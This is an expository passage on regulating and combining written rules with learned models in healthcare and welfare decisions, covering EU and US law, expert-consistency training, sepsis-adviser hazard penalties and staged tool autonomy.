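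Since January 2024, Medicare has required the private plans it funds to base decisions about care on the individual patient's circumstances. In guidance the following month, it explained that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but can't stop paying based on that prediction alone. The conduct alleged in the nH Predict case closely matches what the guidance prohibits, though Lokken received care before the requirement took effect.

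Under California's law, which took effect in January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's software also can't rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it applies even if the tool is only a list of matching codes.

A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' claims reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial, wholly or partly. Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, forbids denials based solely on AI, and Maryland has also restricted insurers' use of AI. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial for lack of medical necessity individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

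Arizona's approach seems the most useful of these, because it regulates the review and doesn't depend on a definition of AI. A doctor who signs 50 denials a minute would find it hard to claim independent judgement on each one. But regulators have to look at how long reviews take, since every denial will carry a signature whether or not anyone read the file. State laws also have limited reach, because federal law generally exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance rules and governs most of what Medicare's private plans do.

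### European duties and dates

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system must generate logs automatically, and both the provider and the user organisation must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is short for this purpose, given that the Boston team had to look back more than three years.

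These duties were due to start in August 2026. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include emergency triage and decisions to grant or reclaim public benefits. For AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they agreed on 2 August 2028.

Robodebt reclaimed benefits, yet the Act probably wouldn't have covered it. To count as AI under the Act, a system must infer how to produce its output, and the accompanying text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's division by 26. Older expert systems such as MYCIN could still count, because the European Commission's guidelines include programs that draw conclusions from knowledge encoded by medical experts. Special rules for software that is hard to predict make sense, but a government shouldn't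 assume that a simple calculation needs less oversight.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective tool can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The patient still has to prove the defect and its link to the injury. Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

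That could be very difficult with a learned model, so the directive shifts some of the burden to the manufacturer. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect, or the defect's link to the injury, if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive can also treat someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, which could include a hospital that retrains a model it bought.

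The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a patient whose heart attack was missed could claim under it. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as a false welfare debt. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove.

People can also ask for an explanation under the EU's data protection law. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to know the procedure and principles actually used on her data, in a form she could understand. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that it might help to show how different data about her would have changed the result. If a company says this would reveal trade secrets, it has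 to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

This standard suits both kinds of tool. A developer can change one fact and rerun a learned model as easily as a written rule, though the result shows only the effect of that change. Under the same standard, publishing a rule doesn't by itself explain a decision to the person affected.

The right applies to decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies on it heavily. The rule may therefore still cover an organisation whose reviewer signs whatever the software proposes. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in certain decisions, including ones in which a person took part.

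### When a readable rule helps

Readable rules make accountability easier mainly after an investigation has begun. Investigators can question whoever wrote a rule, compare the rule with the law and work out whom it affected, without the developer's cooperation. With a learned model, they may need the training data, the model and somebody able to test it. The researchers who found racial bias in the health-cost tool had thousands of patients' records from a hospital system, which an individual patient could not have obtained.

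But even when a rule is readable, someone still has to investigate it. Doctors' protests ended Stanford's vaccine formula within days. Robodebt's even simpler division lasted about four years because its targets were hundreds of thousands of separate people, many of them poor, who each received a letter and assumed the government had calculated correctly. Cigna's PxDx list was also readable, but only Cigna could see it.

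For the people affected, it matters more that someone must give them the reason and that they can challenge it before paying. A Robodebt letter could have shown the calculation in one line: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight. Anyone who had worked only half the year would have seen that it wrongly spread their income across all 26 fortnights.

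## Choosing and combining the two methods

Builders should settle six questions before they choose between written rules and learning from records, including whether people will need a reason they can challenge. The answers often favor different methods, which is a good reason to combine the two.

### Six questions

| Question | Points towards written rules | Points towards learning |
|---|---|---|
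| Can experts state the rule, and do they agree on it? | Yes | No, but they decide well in practice |
| Were past decisions good? | No, or nobody knows | Yes |
| Do the records show what happened to each person? | No | Yes, including people the experts turned away |
| How fast do conditions change? | Suddenly, in ways someone can describe | Gradually, with plenty of new data |
| How costly is a rare error? | Very, and experts can name it in advance | Less, or the error is common enough to appear in the data |
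| Must someone justify each decision to the person affected? | Yes | No |

Experts may disagree about a rule even when they can state it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional treatment for septic shock, in which sepsis makes blood pressure fall dangerously. Doctors aimed for an average pressure above 65 mmHg and usually gave at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. If that wasn't enough, they added vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A programmer could encode these rules quickly, but many doctors now doubt that one target suits every patient, and they still debate the balance between fluid and drugs.

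Learning from records doesn't settle such a dispute, because the records contain both sides' decisions. *Precision medicine in sepsis* warns that a model trained on routine records may recommend what clinicians did, which isn't necessarily what would have worked. Before training a model to copy past decisions, a hospital should have a few experts review a random sample without knowing who made each decision. If the reviewers reject one decision in five, even a model that copies the decisions perfectly will give bad advice about a fifth of the time.

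A tool that learns from recorded outcomes can improve on the experts if the outcome is close to what the builders care about and treatment hasn't hidden the danger, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

Rules are better suited to sudden changes, such as moving a tool to another department, because editing a rule is quicker than retraining a model. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of learned treatment advisers, describes an assessment of an intensive care sepsis adviser for use in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% had received no treatment. A written rule would also work poorly without the measurements it needs, but its author could at least specify what to do when one is missing.

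Rare but serious errors also favour rules. If a drug combination kills one patient in 50,000, a hospital's records may contain no example, but a pharmacist can take the warning from a textbook. In the 1996 article *Integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition through direct interaction with domain experts*, Webb makes the general point that experts can draw on books, colleagues and common sense where the example cases are inadequate, while a program can search large sets of cases for solutions that experts overlook.

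A system that has to justify each decision can still learn from observation. People could read the learned soybean rules, which were short, and the curves in the pneumonia model. But the requirement excludes any model whose owner can't give the patient a reason that the patient could dispute.

For the triage tool, the answers are mixed. Nurses agree with one another only moderately, the records include some outcomes, and a rare mistake can kill a patient. This suggests combining a learned estimate of risk with written rules for the few emergencies that no one should miss. Developers of language-model assistants already use both written principles and demonstrations, and researchers have tested several other combinations.

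### Experts and a program writing rules together

Webb's article describes the Knowledge Factory, a program that lets an expert and a learning algorithm work on the same set of rules without a knowledge engineer. If the expert writes a rule and marks it as reliable, the algorithm leaves it alone. If the expert marks it as only roughly right, the algorithm may adjust it to fit example cases, changing as little as it can.

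Suppose the triage nurse enters two rules. One puts patients whose heart rate exceeds their systolic blood pressure at level 2, and the nurse locks it. The other moves patients over 70 up a level, and the nurse marks it as approximate. After comparing the second rule with past cases, the algorithm might raise the age cutoff to 75.

To explain such a change, the program can list patients for whom the rule gave the right answer, patients it wrongly included and patients it wrongly left out. This suits experts, who are used to discussing cases. The nurse might notice that most of the wrongly included patients were over 70 but had come in with minor cuts. The nurse could then add the reason for the visit as a new fact, which the algorithm couldn't have done by itself. The program would mark it as "unknown" in the old cases until someone filled it in.

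Webb tried the program informally with doctors and financial analysts, who had no trouble reading or writing the rules. In 1999, Webb, Wells and Zheng reported a formal experiment in which adding the learning algorithm made people's rules more accurate and quicker to build. This fits the earlier finding that teams wrote good rules for processing cheques when they could study past records.

The nurse can also lock a bad rule, and the algorithm can then show cases that contradict it but can't correct it. Webb was too optimistic in writing that the algorithm would have social biases such as racism only if someone explicitly directed it to. The health-cost tool underestimated Black patients' needs without any such instruction.

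### Copying experts only where they agree

Builders can also use experts' decisions for some cases and outcomes for the rest. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed a way to do this and tested it on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

Call workers there decide which reports to investigate. The county gives them a learned tool that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home. Removal is a proxy for danger that leaves out families whose children are at risk but who could stay together with some help. Experienced workers may recognise those families, but training a tool only on removals does not teach it to rank them highly.

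The method starts with a model that predicts the workers' decisions. It picks out the cases in which the model is at least 95% sure what a worker would decide. High certainty might only reflect one person's habits, for instance if the same worker always takes the weekend calls. So the method estimates how much each prediction would change if a given worker's decisions counted slightly more, and discards cases that depend on one or a few people. The final model then learns from these answers:

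answer = the workers' decision, where they agree; the recorded outcome, everywhere else

This also helps where outcomes are missing. If workers never investigate a certain kind of call, nobody learns what happened to the child, and the workers' agreement is the only information available.

The researchers used 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014. The combined model was much better than a model trained only on removals at giving high rankings to families who later received services and to reports that investigators confirmed, and it was about as good at predicting removals. The researchers could check the improvement only because the county had recorded services and confirmations, which they kept out of the training data. They could check only calls that workers had investigated, so the results don't cover children whose calls workers dismissed.

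Experts can agree and still be wrong, and simulations showed that the method can fail badly when experts share a prejudice. The simulations combined real vital signs from an emergency department with invented patient needs and invented decisions by 20 triage experts.

| Simulated experts | AUC when trained on outcomes only | AUC of the combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable for some patients, guessing for others | 0.796 | 0.858 |
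| All wrongly dismiss 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All dismiss every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method withstood strong bias as long as the experts sometimes decided the other way. When they always dismissed women, it treated the prejudice as expertise. Nobody can tell the two apart from the records alone, so someone who knows the field has to review what the experts agree on before a model learns it.

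De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a version that gives no recommendation where experts agree. That avoids reinforcing workers' confidence in a shared mistake. But it would be less useful to a small hospital that wants the tool to make up for not having such experts.

### Turning records into tips

A program can also learn from records and then give people a rule to remember. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) tests this with a computer game about running a kitchen. Players assign chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and try to finish four burgers in as few steps as possible.

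The program first worked out the best strategy for the game. It then went through records of people playing and tested possible tips of the form "if this happens, do that":

value of a tip = average over games of Σ [Q(s, action with the tip) − Q(s, player's own action)]

Here s is the situation at each step, and Q is the result the player could expect from taking that action and then playing perfectly. For example, if the player would finish in 38 steps by leaving the server idle and in 36 by making the server cook, the tip saves two steps at that point. A tip that changes only harmless choices gains almost nothing, no matter how often players depart from the best strategy.

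In the harder version of the game, the chef leaves after two rounds. The program's tip was "Server should cook twice." A group of 172 earlier players had voted for "Server should cook once", which was wrong. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,011 new players to see the program's tip, the players' tip, no tip, or a tip from a simpler program that only looked for common differences from the best strategy. In the last round, 19% of players with the program's tip found the fastest solution. Fewer than 1% in each of the other groups did, and the simpler program's tip made players perform worse.

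People were slow to accept the good tip to have the server cook, because the server is bad at cooking and they had just learned to give that job to others. The share who followed the tip more than doubled over four rounds as they saw it work. A nurse might not get to try a strange tip on several similar patients and compare the results, so a hospital would need to explain the tip or let staff practise it in a simulation.

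The researchers could also calculate the perfect strategy, which is impossible for most medical work. In such cases, Bastani and colleagues suggest learning from the best workers instead.

An exact recommendation may still be better in the short term. In Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's *Precise or Broad?*, people planned when to charge an electric car on a long drive. Exact amounts helped most while people were receiving advice. Broader guidance could leave them better prepared once the advice stopped, if the new route was substantially but not completely different. An employer whose staff must cope when the tool fails therefore has a reason to teach the general rule, even if results are somewhat worse in the short term.

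### Safety scenarios for a sepsis adviser

Experts who can't say which treatment is best may still agree on what is dangerous. Researchers at Imperial College London used this kind of agreement to test their AI Clinician, the system mentioned earlier that advises on sepsis treatment in intensive care.

The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning to find which doses of fluid and a vasopressor were linked to 90-day survival in the records of 17,083 patients. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, matches the patient to one of 750 typical states, and suggests doses of both. Its makers had already imposed one written limit, allowing it to choose only doses that clinicians used fairly often, as they explain in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal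 treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) added four hazards, defined using expert opinion and published research.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 2.5% |
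| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 37.4% |

The researchers first compared the AI Clinician's recommendations with clinicians' decisions. The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions in three of the four scenarios, and the difference in the fourth wasn't statistically significant. The researchers then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for every recorded decision that matched a hazard.

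Across 984,269 points in the records, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929, or 12% fewer than the clinicians. This is a modest improvement for decisions that the researchers call obviously dangerous. A penalty discourages a choice without forbidding it. *Beyond Prediction* describes another sepsis model in which safety limits on vasopressors reduced unsafe dose changes by 77.7%.

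Ordinary software could block all four kinds of decision, but some were probably deliberate. Doctors may keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages, and the records probably included some dying patients whose doctors had chosen not to treat their low blood pressure. A warning that the doctor has to answer would allow those exceptions. Festor and colleagues didn't test whether patients did better when doctors avoided the hazards, so the study shows that the tool follows the experts' rules more often, not that it is safe.

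### A rule for patients the model misses

Written rules can also make up for a weakness that testing has found in a learned model. In an invented example, 200 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a dangerous condition. The hospital's written rule raises 1,000 alerts and catches 160 of the 200 patients. A new learned model raises 800 alerts and catches 175.

The model looks better on both counts, but it misses 16 of the 20 cases in one subgroup of 300 patients, compared with only 9 of the 180 cases among everyone else. The hospital therefore adds a rule that flags everyone in the subgroup. The model had already flagged 40 of them, so the rule adds 260 alerts, raising the total from 800 to 1,060. It also catches the 16 missed cases, raising the number caught from 175 to 191.

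| Tool | Alerts | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 1,000 | 160 | 40 | 840 |
| Learned model | 800 | 175 | 25 | 625 |
| Learned model, plus everyone in the subgroup | 1,060 | 191 | 9 | 869 |

The extra rule catches 16 more patients and causes 244 more false alarms, about 15 for each extra patient. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what follows an alert. If a nurse spends five minutes on each one, the 260 new alerts take just under 22 hours, or about 80 minutes per extra patient. Most hospitals would accept that to prevent a death, but they might not if each alert led to a risky biopsy.

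More alerts can also make staff less careful with all of them. Suppose staff respond properly to 90% of correct alerts from the model alone, and so help about 158 patients. With the extra rule, they would have to respond properly to at least 82% of the 191 correct alerts to help as many. If false alarms pushed the rate below that, the hospital would help fewer patients than it did without the rule.

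A fix with fewer false alarms may be available. The hospital could check how its old written rule performs in the subgroup. If that rule catches 15 of the 20 cases with 90 alerts, the hospital could use it for those 300 patients and the learned model for everyone else. The combination would catch 186 cases with 850 alerts. Flagging the whole subgroup instead would catch five more patients but raise 205 more false alarms, or 41 for each additional patient caught.

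### Authority in stages

A hospital can also combine the methods over time by letting a tool learn from an expert while written conditions control how much it may do. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes four stages, applied separately to each skill. The proposal comes from the AI vendor Pheo.

| Stage | What the tool does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Studies records of the expert's work and produces nothing | Guides what it learns |
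| Sandbox | Writes drafts that have no effect | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Prepares work for use | Approves each item before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Acts under continuous monitoring | Steps in when something unusual happens |

In the last stage, the tool is no longer decision support. A hospital could reasonably stop at drafting for anything that affects treatment.

Under the proposal, a tool needs only a person's approval to enter the sandbox stage. Its work is then divided into batches, and its correction rate is the share of each batch that a person corrected. To advance, the tool needs a correction rate that is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If a reliable automatic quality score exists, enough of the work must also pass it. Someone must then approve the promotion, so any later investigator can see who approved it and when. The tool is demoted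 automatically if the correction rate rises too far or the requests become too unfamiliar.

With a limit of 5%, a tool whose correction rates were 12%, 9%, 6% and 4% could advance, but a tool with a steady rate of 1% could not, because its rate never falls. A hospital adopting the idea should probably stop requiring improvement once the rate is low enough.

Corrections may be rare only because the reviewer has stopped paying attention, so Weber and Taneja recommend regular checks with planted errors. Corrections may also be rare because a batch contains too few difficult cases. If a dangerous condition affects 2% of patients, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that a batch of 50 patients includes no one with it. The hospital should require a minimum number of dangerous cases before promotion, using old records if necessary.

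The evidence for the proposal is thin. Its pilot used 40 to 60 prompts for each version of the system, and another language model scored the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when the developers gave the system a structured account of the expert's method and style as well as the expert's documents. It fell to 0.930 on unfamiliar topics and recovered after a change of technique. Weber and Taneja report no margins of error. The pilot didn't test promotion or demotion, so it provides no direct evidence that the stages make a tool safer.

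### Conflicts and gaps nobody listed

A tool that combines written rules with a model trained on past cases will sometimes produce conflicting recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a conflict between sepsis guidelines and treatment that suits the individual patient. Suppose a rule sets 2.1 litres of fluid for a 70-kilogram patient, but the model recommends 1 litre because similar patients with weak hearts did badly when given more. Averaging the two gives 1.55 litres, which neither source supports. The builders have to decide beforehand which source takes priority and when the clinician should see both recommendations.

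Always giving the rule priority would be simple, but it could remove much of the benefit of learning. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that a tool meant to improve on ordinary care has to recommend something different from it. Since nobody knows the ideal treatment for sepsis, some advice that looks unsafe may be better than usual practice. A reasonable compromise is to block only advice that almost every expert rejects and to show clinicians the disagreement in other cases. The hospital can then review the conflicts. If clinicians nearly always side with the model against a particular rule, the rule may be out of date, or the clinicians may be trusting the model too much.

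Rules can cover only the gaps that someone has thought of. Festor and colleagues' four hazards don't include giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure, so a model could pass every test and still recommend it. Some gaps are also hard to put into a rule. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system's advice with the original treatment of 6,928 sepsis patients. The advice was better overall but significantly worse in complex cases, which a programmer can't easily define in a rule.

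Doctors partly made up for that gap themselves. The researchers gave 228 critical-care physicians six complex decisions with the system's imperfect advice. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas following every recommendation would have led to the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians given less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time. This is more encouraging than the mammogram experiment, perhaps because the weak advice prompted the physicians to reconsider, but they still missed the best treatment in over 40% of decisions.

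Clinicians may also want help most where a tool is weakest. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine sepsis care and more open to it for complex decisions. Five people are too few to generalise from, but a hospital should find out whether its own staff feel the same way before deciding where to offer advice.

Retraining can also close the gap that a rule was added to fill. In the invented example, the retrained model might handle the subgroup well, so that the extra rule produces false alarms for little benefit, while a new weakness appears in another group. The hospital should repeat the comparison after every update. It should also examine a random sample of patients whom neither the model nor the rules flagged.
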